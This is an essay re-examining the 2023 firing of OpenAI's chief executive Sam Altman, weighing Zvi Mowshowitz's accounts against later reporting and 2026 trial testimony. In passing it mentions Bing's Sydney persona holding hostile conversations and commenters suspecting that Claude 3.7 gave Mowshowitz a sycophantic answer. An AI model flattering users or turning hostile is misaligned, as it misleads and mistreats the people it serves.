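# Zvi Mowshowitz's "Battle of the Board Redux": the 2023 firing of Sam Altman re-examined

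## The November 2023 firing and Mowshowitz's two accounts of it

On 31 March 2025 the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz published *OpenAI #12: Battle of the Board Redux*, an essay about the week in November 2023 when the directors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then failed to keep him out. Mowshowitz wrote the essay in response to a long excerpt that the Wall Street Journal had published days earlier from its reporter Keach Hagey's forthcoming biography of Altman. He thought the excerpt settled most of what people had been arguing about for sixteen months.

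Mowshowitz writes a newsletter of long commentaries on AI, many of which also appear on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss the dangers of advanced AI. He believes that future AI might escape human control or kill everyone. He had written about the OpenAI crisis as it happened, so he had already published a position on it when he read Hagey's article.

### OpenAI and its board in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and its charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019 it added a commercial company to raise capital. Employees and investors held stakes in that company, including a minority stake held by Microsoft, but the nonprofit controlled it. OpenAI warned its investors that they might never make any money.

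The nonprofit's board therefore had unusual power. It answered to no shareholders, chose its own members, and could hire and fire the chief executive of a business worth tens of billions of dollars. Under bylaws from January 2016, a majority of directors could remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

OpenAI's board had six directors in November 2023. Three worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three came from outside and held no equity in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Three other directors had left earlier and had not been replaced. The outside directors needed a fourth vote for a majority to remove Altman,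 and Sutskever provided it.

### Five days in November

Around noon in San Francisco on Friday 17 November, the directors fired Altman on a video call. He was in Las Vegas for the Grand Prix. Brockman was not on the call; Sutskever told him soon afterwards that he would lose the chairmanship but keep his job. Hardly anyone else knew beforehand. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had learned on Thursday night that she would become interim chief executive, and Microsoft got about a minute's notice.

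OpenAI (2023) publicly explained the firing in one paragraph of its announcement that day. It stated that a "deliberative review process" had led the board to conclude that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this had hindered the board in doing its job, and that the board had lost confidence in his ability to lead. Being candid here means telling the directors, truthfully and in time, what they need to know to oversee the company. The board gave no example of Altman failing to do this. The rest of the announcement was mostly about Murati, whom the directors called "exceptionally qualified" for the interim post.

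Brockman resigned within hours, as did three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor. Over the weekend investors and Microsoft pressed for Altman's return. The directors let two deadlines to resign pass, at five o'clock on Saturday and again on Sunday. According to press reports, they had agreed in principle to resign, but the talks stalled over who would replace them and whether they would have to issue a statement clearing Altman of wrongdoing. On Sunday Altman was back in OpenAI's offices to negotiate, wearing a visitor's badge. By then Murati, whom the board had chosen to replace Altman, was trying to rehire him and Brockman. The board looked for someone else and, after at least two candidates had reportedly declined the job, appointed Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch.

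Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded within hours, early on Monday US Eastern time, announcing that Altman and Brockman would join the company to lead a new AI research group. That morning Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

The employees' letter came the same day, Monday. Its signatories threatened to leave for Microsoft, which they said had assured them of jobs for everyone, unless every director resigned and Altman and Brockman were reinstated. They complained that the board had never produced written evidence for its allegations, despite many requests. An early count put the signatures at 505 out of about 700 employees; the final figure was 745 out of 770, or roughly 97 per cent. Murati's name was first on the list. Sutskever, who had helped to fire Altman on Friday, was twelfth, and was therefore demanding his own resignation from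 the board.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* reported that the old board had still refused to give specific reasons for firing him. On Wednesday the 22nd, *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (DW, 2023) reported that the new board had three members: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only member of the old board to stay. Neither Altman nor Brockman regained a seat, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

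Altman and Taylor formalised the handover at the end of the month in two messages to staff, published together as *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board, and Murati returned to her old post. Altman wrote that he bore Sutskever "zero ill will", thanked Toner and McCauley for their work on the settlement, and noted that the company had not lost a single employee. He did not address the charge about candour. On 8 December Taylor added that he and Summers had hired two lawyers from the firm WilmerHale to review what had happened.

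### "The Battle of the Board"

While the outcome was still open, Mowshowitz simply compiled the facts and saw no villains, "only people trying their best" under great stress. He had changed his mind by 22 November, the morning after the agreement, when he published "The Battle of the Board". One of its first headings is "This is a Fight For Control; Altman Started it".

The directors were still silent, so Mowshowitz pieced the story together from newspaper reports, above all a New York Times article about Altman and Toner. In October 2023 Toner and two co-authors had published an academic paper on how AI companies signal that they take safety seriously. They judged Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, more favourably than OpenAI. The Times had seen an email in which Altman said he had reprimanded Toner, because he thought any criticism from a director "carries a lot of weight"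 and the paper was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, was investigating the company. Senior people at OpenAI, including Sutskever, then discussed whether Toner should leave the board.

From this, Mowshowitz argued that control of OpenAI depended on board votes, because the board's only real powers were to choose the chief executive and its own members. Altman could count on two of the six votes, his own and Brockman's. Mowshowitz thought the paper was trivial, doubted that Altman believed it had done harm, and concluded that Altman had used it as a pretext to get Toner off the board. He presumed that Altman would then have reshaped the rest of the board. On this reading, the other four directors had one chance to stop Altman. If Sutskever was willing, they could fire him then, with the Thanksgiving holiday to soften the transition. Otherwise, he would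 finish taking over.

The email and the discussion of Toner's seat were reported facts, but Mowshowitz inferred the pretext and the plan behind it. He sometimes acknowledged this, writing that the drama was "potentially manufactured" and that nobody outside knew what the board knew. He also listed other things a director might have held against Altman, such as raising tens of billions of dollars for a chip company, planning a hardware venture while running OpenAI, and cutting prices in ways that deepened the dependence on Microsoft. He guessed that the board stayed silent because there was probably no single damning act, only many small ones, and people who hear ten examples tend to judge the case by the weakest.

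Mowshowitz thought the result was a draw of sorts. He wrote that Altman "very much did not get an obviously controlled board" and that much would depend on what Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo found when they investigated.

Mowshowitz kept writing about the firing. In his post *OpenAI: The Board Expands*, he stood by his account and discussed a further New York Times report, which named Murati and Sutskever as major sources of the information that had led the board to act. Murati strongly denied this. In May 2024 Toner publicly explained the board's decision, saying that Altman had withheld information from the directors and misinformed them about safety processes, and that two executives had given them screenshots and documents as evidence that he lied. Hagey's article appeared ten months later.

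### Hagey's book and the second account

Hagey's *The Optimist* came out on 20 May 2025, seven weeks after Mowshowitz's post, so he was responding only to the newspaper excerpt. The book is a full, extensively reported biography that begins with Altman's childhood in St. Louis. The publisher's British page lists more than 200 interviews. The American description lists more than 250, with Altman's family, friends, colleagues and investors, as well as hours of conversation with Altman himself. The investor Peter Thiel, a friend of Altman's, spoke to Hagey on the record, and a review in *Kirkus Reviews* quotes him telling her that people should treat Altman "as more of a messiah figure". According to Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, the excerpt is based on dozens of interviews with insiders.

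Altman's cooperation makes the book more credible, because he had the chance to give his side and Hagey did not rely only on his enemies' testimony. But his cooperation does not mean he accepts her version of the firing, and he was not always forthcoming. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Optimist* notes that he mostly equivocated when she asked him about OpenAI's part in setting off an AI arms race. The number of interviews also doesn't show who supplied which scene. Mowshowitz guessed, while stressing that he had no private knowledge, that Murati was a source for both the article and the board. If so, the excerpt and the board's case against Altman rely on the same person on some points, and their agreement on those points is weaker evidence than if they had independent sources.

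Mowshowitz thought the big news in the excerpt was about Murati. Hagey reported that much of the directors' detailed evidence had come from Murati, that they had counted on her to steady the staff after the firing, and that they felt unable to reveal her role. Murati then helped lead the revolt against them. The excerpt also contains several specific allegations about what Altman told, or failed to tell, the board and his colleagues.

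Having read it, Mowshowitz urged his readers to "Focus Only On What Matters", and listed five things that in his view do:

1. Altman behaved in toxic and dishonest ways that, if the claims about them are true, merited his firing.
2. The motives for the firing were these ordinary kinds of misbehaviour by a chief executive.
3. Altman's allies succeeded in spreading a highly false story about the events.
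4. OpenAI could easily have moved forward under a different chief executive if Altman had not threatened to blow it up.
5. Altman now effectively controls OpenAI, and his statements that the board can fire him mean very little in practice.

Mowshowitz also wrote that the story he put together in 2023 "has been confirmed" and that most of the important remaining questions now had definite answers. He added that anonymous sources had since told him the main points of his account were true, though nobody else can check this.

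The excerpt could confirm some parts of the 2023 account more than others. Both posts centre on the reported attempt to push out Toner and on a picture of many smaller deceptions adding up. Hagey's own summary of the causes fits that reading fairly well. In TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*, a write-up of a podcast interview with her, she describes "a year-long power struggle about who should be on the board" and specific occasions when the directors felt misled.

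Mowshowitz's position changed between the two posts. In 2023 he wrote at length about a disagreement over OpenAI's purpose, in which outside directors wanted a slower and more cautious company than Altman did, and he counted conflict with the nonprofit's mission among the board's likely reasons for firing him. In 2025 he attributes the firing to ordinary misconduct and treats the excerpt as having ruled out the other reasons. He also wrote in 2023 that both sides were "credibly willing to blow up OpenAI" rather than surrender the board, but in 2025 he says this only of Altman. Finally, the new board looked like an open question on 22 November 2023, but in 2025 he says Altman controls it. An article about how the firing came about could bear on the first two changes, while the third rests mostly on events at OpenAI after Altman returned.

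## Did Altman's conduct justify the firing?

Mowshowitz bases his case for the firing on eight allegations, which he lists as key facts from Hagey's excerpt. Some concern the joint safety board, an OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed new models before release and was separate from the board of directors. Several of the people involved have since testified in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder of OpenAI, accused Altman of betraying its nonprofit mission.

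| What Altman allegedly did | Whom he misled | First public | Sworn testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched ChatGPT without telling the board beforehand | The board | May 2024 | Yes: Toner and Shivon Zilis, another former director |
| Did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund | The board | May 2024 | General |
| Did not tell the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without safety approval | The board | March 2025 (his silence about the test) | General |
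| Said the joint safety board had approved three GPT-4 enhancements, when it had approved one | The board | March 2025 | General |
| Said OpenAI's lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip safety review | Murati | March 2025 | Yes: Murati |
| Said McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board | Sutskever | December 2023 | In part: Sutskever, on discussing Toner's departure with Altman |
| Undermined Murati and discouraged her from talking to the board | Mainly a complaint about management | March 2024 in outline, March 2025 in detail | Yes: Murati, on being undermined |
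| Promised both Pachocki and Sutskever that they could direct research | Pachocki and Sutskever | March 2025 | Yes: Sutskever, on conflicting statements |

"General" means that former directors testified under oath to a pattern of dishonesty that would include the incident. They may also have testified about the incident itself, since the trial reports cover only parts of long depositions.

Some of this was already public by March 2025. The press first reported the McCauley story the month after the firing. In May 2024, Toner publicly accused Altman of "in some cases outright lying to the board", as Fortune (2024) reported. Hagey mainly added specific incidents involving the joint safety board and Altman's treatment of his executives.

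### Silence, false statements and bad management

Altman allegedly kept quiet about ChatGPT, the Startup Fund and the India test. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed, but she concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee the company. Zilis said the entire board had voiced "extreme concern". She works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, so she is hardly neutral, but her account agrees with Toner's on this point.

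The Startup Fund carried OpenAI's name and held $175 million, but Altman owned it personally. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the excerpt, explains that OpenAI's investors would therefore not receive any of its profits. Al-Sibai writes that a director found the problem by chance in the summer of 2023, and that the board needed months to find out who owned the fund. Altman answered that the arrangement was temporary and for tax reasons, and that he did not benefit from it. That may well be true, but the directors still needed to know, because part of their job was to judge whether their chief executive had conflicts of interest.

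A New Yorker investigation in April 2026 added detail about the India test. According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16* (2026), an employee took McCauley aside as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Altman had spent many hours briefing the board without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told the magazine that people had "completely ignored" the missing review.

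In his March 2025 post, Mowshowitz adds that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to run the test, which would make Altman responsible for the breach as well as for staying silent about it. He also connects the test with Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose strange and hostile conversations became notorious in early 2023. He argues that deploying Sydney "plausibly had permanent effects on all future AIs" because the results entered the data used to train later models. This is speculation, and even if it is true, it has little bearing on how badly Altman behaved, since Altman could hardly have foreseen it.

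Making false statements is a more serious charge than staying silent, but lying is harder to prove because the speaker must know the statement is false. In winter 2022, Altman told the board that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one. Altman could have been careless or badly briefed, but directors who rely on the chief executive for safety information would have reason to worry about that too.

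The GPT-4 Turbo allegation is better documented. Murati had a screenshot of a Slack message in which Altman claimed that a lawyer had said the model needed no safety review. When she followed up, the lawyer told her he had not said that. Mowshowitz thinks the decision to skip the review was "not crazy" but objects to the alleged lie about the legal advice.

The remaining complaints are mostly about management. Murati said that Brockman, who reported to her, went around her to Altman whenever they disagreed. After she complained, Altman allegedly brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. If so, he treated a colleague unpleasantly and also cut the directors off from a source of information. In his memo, Sutskever described Altman's promises to him and Pachocki as lying, but Altman could also have made them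 because he hates telling anyone no.

### The memo and the trial

The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records testimony Sutskever gave under oath on 1 October 2025, before the trial. He describes a 52-page memo he sent to the three outside directors, one of whom, probably D'Angelo, had asked whether he had screenshots. The memo began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever thought firing Altman was the right response. He sent the memo in a disappearing email because he feared leaks, and did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

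The New Yorker's figure is about seventy pages. The counts probably differ because Sutskever wrote a separate memo about Brockman, and according to Mowshowitz's summary of the article, the seventy pages covered both Altman and Brockman. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who wrote the article, found no single conclusive piece of evidence in the documents. They described "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", a phrase that Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) also quotes.

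Sutskever testified that "most or all" of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked him whether he had checked several of the memo's allegations. One was that Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was relating a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap about it. He also hadn't spoken to Jason Kwon, the lawyer in the GPT-4 Turbo story, and did not know whether the model had gone through review or whether Altman had opposed that. He said it hadn't occurred to him to ask because he "fully believed" Murati.

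These admissions weaken the memo as evidence. Sutskever himself concluded that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". But he also said he had learned no facts since then that changed his view, and some of the memo came from his own experience. He testified that Altman had told him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run".

Murati's own testimony is therefore stronger evidence than the memo that repeated her claims. The jury saw her recorded deposition on 6 May 2026. A lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth about the legal department and GPT-4 Turbo (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). She answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Asked if Altman had been candid with her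 by the autumn of 2023, she replied "Not always". She also said that he had undermined her and set executives against each other.

This is first-hand evidence of what Altman told her. But she depends on Kwon for what the lawyers had actually advised, and only Kwon and Altman know what they said to each other. There may have been a misunderstanding.

Murati complained of Altman's "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", but had wanted him to remain chief executive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that Sutskever told the court on 11 May that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Murati and Sutskever both now run their own AI companies, but Sutskever also disclosed a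 stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, so he had a lot to lose by damaging its chief executive.

Toner and McCauley, the two outside directors who had lost their seats, both gave evidence. Toner said there had been "no one single cause", only a pattern involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. McCauley described "buckets of concerns" that included lies, and "repeated crisis events" arising from Altman's behaviour, Piedmont Exedra reported. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Their accounts call for some caution because both women were defending a decision for which they had been criticised for years, but Toner's account matches what she had said publicly two years earlier.

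Altman took the stand on 12 May. Musk's lawyers used testimony from Altman's former colleagues to attack his credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court* reports that one of the lawyers, Steven Molo, asked him, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman said he disagreed with the witnesses who had depicted him as dishonest. He told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026). That denies the general charge but does not explain any particular incident. The New Yorker reported a less confident response from the days after the firing. When the board pressed him on a call to acknowledge a pattern of deception, he replied, "I can't change my personality," according to people on the call. Altman told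 the magazine he did not recall saying this.

On 18 May, after about two hours, the nine jurors agreed unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Field (2026), in *Elon Musk loses his case against Sam Altman*, reported that they found two claims outside the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for suing, and that a third also failed. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The result was a victory for Altman, because Musk had asked the court to remove him from OpenAI's leadership. But it did not clear Altman of dishonesty, since the jury did not have to decide whom to believe. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, notes that the jury did not rule on the merits even of Musk's complaint, which was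 about OpenAI turning into a for-profit business. The court was not asked to decide whether the directors were right to fire Altman in 2023.

### Was the McCauley claim enough on its own?

Mowshowitz thinks one allegation would have justified the firing even if all the others were false. According to the excerpt, Altman falsely told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board because of her academic paper. Mowshowitz writes that if a chief executive lies to directors about one another to gain control of the board, the board should fire them "pretty much no matter what".

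The argument is stronger than it may look, because this kind of lie, unlike the others, undermines the board's ability to correct the chief executive. If directors catch him hiding an investment fund, they can demand the accounts and watch him more closely, but only while they remain in office and can trust what they hear about each other. If he removes a director by deceiving her colleagues, the board may not get another chance to correct him.

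For this to hold, Altman must have said it, known it was false and meant it to help push Toner out. McCauley is the best witness to what she said, but she can't know what Altman understood her to mean. Sutskever's deposition supports the background to the story. He testified that he discussed Toner's possible departure with Altman and "at least at one point" supported it, and that he had thought her paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. So Altman was talking to someone who could be persuaded, which gives the alleged lie a purpose. The testimony also shows that the complaint about Toner was not purely Altman's invention, and it makes an exaggerated report of McCauley's opinion somewhat easier to imagine.

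If Altman knowingly made it up, Mowshowitz's conclusion seems right, or nearly so. But the directors did not present their decision this way. Toner swore that there was no single cause, and in 2023 Mowshowitz himself guessed that the board's case consisted of many small things.

### A duty to fire him, or a board of liars?

Mowshowitz writes that the board had a fiduciary duty to fire Altman unless its members "are outright lying about what happened". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in the interests of the organisation one serves, which for directors of a nonprofit means serving its mission.

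Mowshowitz also gave Hagey's article to Claude 3.7, a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and asked whether the decision was justified and necessary if the reporting was accurate. Claude replied that it appeared to be both "from their perspective", though poorly executed. One commenter expected any such prompt to get a sycophantic "yes" and asked how often Mowshowitz got a "no". Another answered that Claude 3.7 did sometimes push back, and a third found the wording neutral. Whether the answer was sycophantic hardly matters, because Mowshowitz had told the model to assume that the article was accurate, and its accuracy is most of what people dispute.

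His dilemma makes a similar leap by leaving out the possibility that the directors honestly believed something untrue. If Murati misunderstood Kwon, or Kwon misremembered his conversation with Altman, then the GPT-4 Turbo allegation is false even though no director lied about it. Sutskever didn't check his material, so this kind of error is a serious possibility for much of the memo. It is much less plausible where the directors had firsthand knowledge. They knew whether anyone had told them about ChatGPT, and they had heard Altman's assurance about the three enhancements. In those cases, any mistake would have to be Altman's, and a board may reasonably treat a mistake more leniently than a lie.

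Even if every allegation is true, the board was not obliged to fire Altman, because it had other options. It could have reprimanded him, required the joint safety board to report to the directors in writing, or suspended him while outside lawyers investigated. The post does not discuss any of these. The directors had grounds for rejecting some of them. A reprimand is of little use if you cannot believe what the person tells you afterwards, and Sutskever feared that any warning would let Altman shut the process down. These objections apply less strongly to a suspension, although Altman's return within five days of being fired suggests that a suspension might not have held either.

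The choice also depended on who would replace Altman. In November 2025, after reading Sutskever's testimony, Mowshowitz wrote that Altman had a "rather severe" problem with lying and manipulation, but that he would not swap him for "a generic replacement executive". Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, had defended Altman as "no more flawed than anyone, more virtuous than most", which Mowshowitz rejected as clearly inaccurate. But someone who prefers Altman to the typical alternative should hesitate to say that a board is legally required to remove him. Mowshowitz could reply that in 2023 the board had a specific successor, Murati, who he thinks could have made it work.

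The largest gap is between being allowed to fire someone and being obliged to. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, came closest to supporting Mowshowitz at the trial. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer said a nonprofit board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. But a board can refuse to accept conduct without dismissing anyone. On dismissal, Schizer said only that it is "appropriate" for a board to discharge a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. He was also relying on facts that Molo had supplied, including the missing review. Sutskever, whose memo made that allegation, had admitted he did not know whether it was true.

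WilmerHale, the law firm that Taylor and Summers had hired, finished its review in March 2024. The forum discussion *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors* quotes its findings that the old board had "acted within its broad discretion" in firing Altman, but that "his conduct did not mandate removal". These findings do not imply that anyone lied. The firm also found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to address their concerns.

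Mowshowitz has since called the investigation "mostly fake". He relies on the New Yorker's account that the inquiry focused on possible criminality and that the lawyers reported orally and released no written report. Altman told the magazine he believed all directors who joined after his return had received the oral briefings, but a person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Zilis also complained in court that the firm had not told the public what really happened. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but he was too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

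Without a report, outsiders can't tell which allegations WilmerHale believed, so its findings can't settle what Altman did. WilmerHale's distinction between discretion and duty is sound regardless of the inquiry's quality. A board that has lost confidence in its chief executive's honesty may dismiss him without proving that it had no alternative. That defeats Mowshowitz's dilemma but leaves intact his more modest claim that Altman's conduct merited the firing. Two directors and two senior executives, one of them also a director, have now sworn that they could not rely on what he told them or that he was not always honest. For a board whose main job was to oversee him, that was reason enough to act.

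## Was the firing about AI safety?

Altman's conduct gave the directors enough reason to fire him, but that does not show why they did it. Many people believed in 2023 that the firing was about AI safety, and some still do. They can mean different things by this. Some mean that the directors acted because they feared what advanced AI could do. Others mean only that some of the false statements Altman allegedly made were about safety reviews. Still others mean that "safety people" and effective altruists plotted to destroy OpenAI. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reason to try to do the most good, and part of it works on risks from advanced AI.

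Mowshowitz doesn't think that fear of AI or a plot explains the firing. He accepts that Altman misled people about safety reviews, but he counts this as one more example of dishonesty.

### The Thiel dinner and the story of a plot

Hagey's excerpt opens at a Los Angeles dinner in mid-November 2023, shortly before the firing, where Peter Thiel warned Altman about effective altruists. The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts* reports that Thiel told him "Eliezer" had "programmed half the people in your company to believe in that stuff". Thiel meant Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher he had once funded, who is known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Altman brushed off the warning by pointing out that Musk, who had raised similar alarms, had left OpenAI in 2018.

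Mowshowitz doesn't doubt that Thiel said this, and thinks Thiel probably believed it, but calls it a "frankly false and paranoid story". He replies "if only!" to the claim that half the company believed in the danger. Thiel also predicted that the safety people would destroy OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks the opposite happened, because the directors gave up their seats to stop Altman and his allies from destroying it. He complains that the excerpt puts Thiel's story first and only later makes clear that the firing had other causes. He feared that many readers would never get that far.

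The Decoder's article covers the evidence that Murati and Sutskever gathered, the Startup Fund and the meetings with human resources, but concludes that Hagey's reporting supports the view that safety concerns were "central to Altman's brief removal". Al-Sibai read the same excerpt and attributed the firing to power struggles. The opening scene may have influenced The Decoder's conclusion, but so may the allegations themselves, several of which involve safety reviews.

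Mowshowitz does think safety played one role. He thinks "tall tales" like Thiel's made Altman and his allies paranoid about safety advocates, and that this led Altman to mislead the board and try to force Toner out. The dinner came too late to have started this, because Altman had already reprimanded Toner in October. Altman could have heard similar warnings earlier, but he didn't sound afraid of a takeover when he replied to Thiel.

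There is better evidence that OpenAI's leaders were worried about the company's reputation. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that they disliked being portrayed in the press as "a bunch of effective altruists". A jury had just convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous supporter, of fraud. Two days before the firing, a senior executive wrote in a Slack channel that included Sutskever that OpenAI needed more "independence", meaning distance from effective altruism. Toner was an obvious concern because she had worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to the movement. But executives can want a director gone for the sake of the company's image without believing she is part of a plot. A person familiar with Altman's thinking told a reporter that Altman admitted being "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director, but denied trying to manipulate the board.

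Mowshowitz blames the plot story largely on Altman's allies and on people who already disliked anyone worried about AI and found EA's bad press useful. The post offers little evidence for this. Thiel was speaking privately, before the firing. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup". Her evidence is second-hand, and the quote doesn't mention effective altruists.

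OpenAI's lawyers were still interested in the connection two years later. At Sutskever's deposition, Sarah Eddy asked him about Toner's link to Open Philanthropy, then about its co-founder Holden Karnofsky and his marriage to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. Sutskever said he had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's link.

But others helped Altman's side. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, called Toner "one of the ringleaders". Sutskever's testimony suggests that this overstates her role, since he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had not talked to Toner very often in 2023. The directors also refused to explain themselves, which left everyone else to guess. Mowshowitz's own guess, in 2023, gave a prominent place to outside directors who wanted OpenAI to slow down.

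### Anthropic and the remark about OpenAI's mission

Two events in the days after the firing seem to fit the idea of a plot. The directors talked to Anthropic about a merger, and Toner told OpenAI's executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission.

Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors about the merger proposal that weekend, probably on Saturday. Under the proposal, Anthropic would have merged with OpenAI and taken over its leadership. Sutskever joined a call with Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, who were excited about the idea but saw practical obstacles. The talks ended almost at once. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about it, but recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Reuters reported that he confirmed the talks again in court in May 2026 and said he was "not excited"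 about a merger.

As soon as the deposition became public, Toner wrote that she had not made the call happen and that no director had supported a merger. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*, which quotes her post, states that Sutskever said she suggested it, but he testified that he didn't know whether she had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. Toner and Sutskever therefore disagree mainly about how keen the other directors were. Mowshowitz finds Toner's correction highly credible, but doesn't explain why. She knows her own views better than Sutskever does, but he was under oath and she had a reason to play the episode down. It is hard to choose between their accounts, particularly as Sutskever could not definitely remember anyone arguing for the merger.

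More importantly, Sutskever placed the approach after the firing, when the directors were facing a revolt and needed someone to run the company. If they had fired Altman to hand OpenAI to Anthropic, it would have been odd to install Murati first. It was also not outlandish for this board to discuss joining a rival. OpenAI's charter promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-minded project that came close to building AGI first. Anthropic was not in that position in November 2023, so the promise did not apply, but the directors served an organisation that had been prepared to put its mission ahead of its independence.

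Toner made her remark at a meeting between the board and the executives. According to Sutskever, the executives argued that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled that Toner said it would be consistent, and that she put it even more directly than that. He said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which she would be right, but that at the time his answer was "definitely" no.

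Toner gave context for the remark in December 2023. She said a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her by arguing that the directors would breach their legal duties if OpenAI fell apart (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). On this account, her point was that the directors owed those duties to the mission, and that keeping the company alive was only a means to it.

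In 2023, Mowshowitz had read Toner's remark more generously, as meaning that a company under Altman's full control, rushing ahead without taking safety seriously enough, might be worse for the mission than no OpenAI at all. She may well have believed that, but Sutskever's version of the exchange doesn't include that condition. Her own explanation is simpler and is enough to explain what she said. Her remark was a terrible thing to tell frightened executives whose support she needed. But she was answering an ultimatum, and her answer is poor evidence that anyone had set out to destroy the company. The directors eventually agreed to Altman's return.

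### Was it a conflict between factions?

One commenter on the March 2025 post accepted that nobody had plotted to shut OpenAI down, but thought Mowshowitz was wrong about safety. Before the excerpt, the allegation was that Altman had lied to directors about other directors. The excerpt added that he had allegedly lied to them about the joint safety board, which the commenter thought made the firing look like a "factional conflict" over safety. The commenter also inferred that Altman had gone after Toner because of what she cared about, and not simply because she was independent. Another commenter asked whether the first was confusing the safety board with the board of directors, but the argument depends on the two being separate, since Altman had allegedly misled the directors, who could fire him, about the safety board, which checked his models.

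One way to test this is to ask whether the four directors would still have fired Altman if his untruths had been unrelated to AI safety. Suppose he had told them that auditors had approved three sets of accounts when they had approved only one, had misreported a lawyer's advice about tax, and had misrepresented McCauley in order to remove a director who had written a critical paper about working conditions.

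The board would probably have fired Altman even if safety had not been a concern. Much of what they held against him had nothing to do with safety, including the Startup Fund, his treatment of Murati and his conflicting promises about who would direct research. Lying about one director's opinion of another damages a board whatever the two disagree about. Schizer, the governance expert on Musk's side, told the court that safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission, but he also said it was unacceptable in itself for Altman to give the board incomplete or unreliable information.

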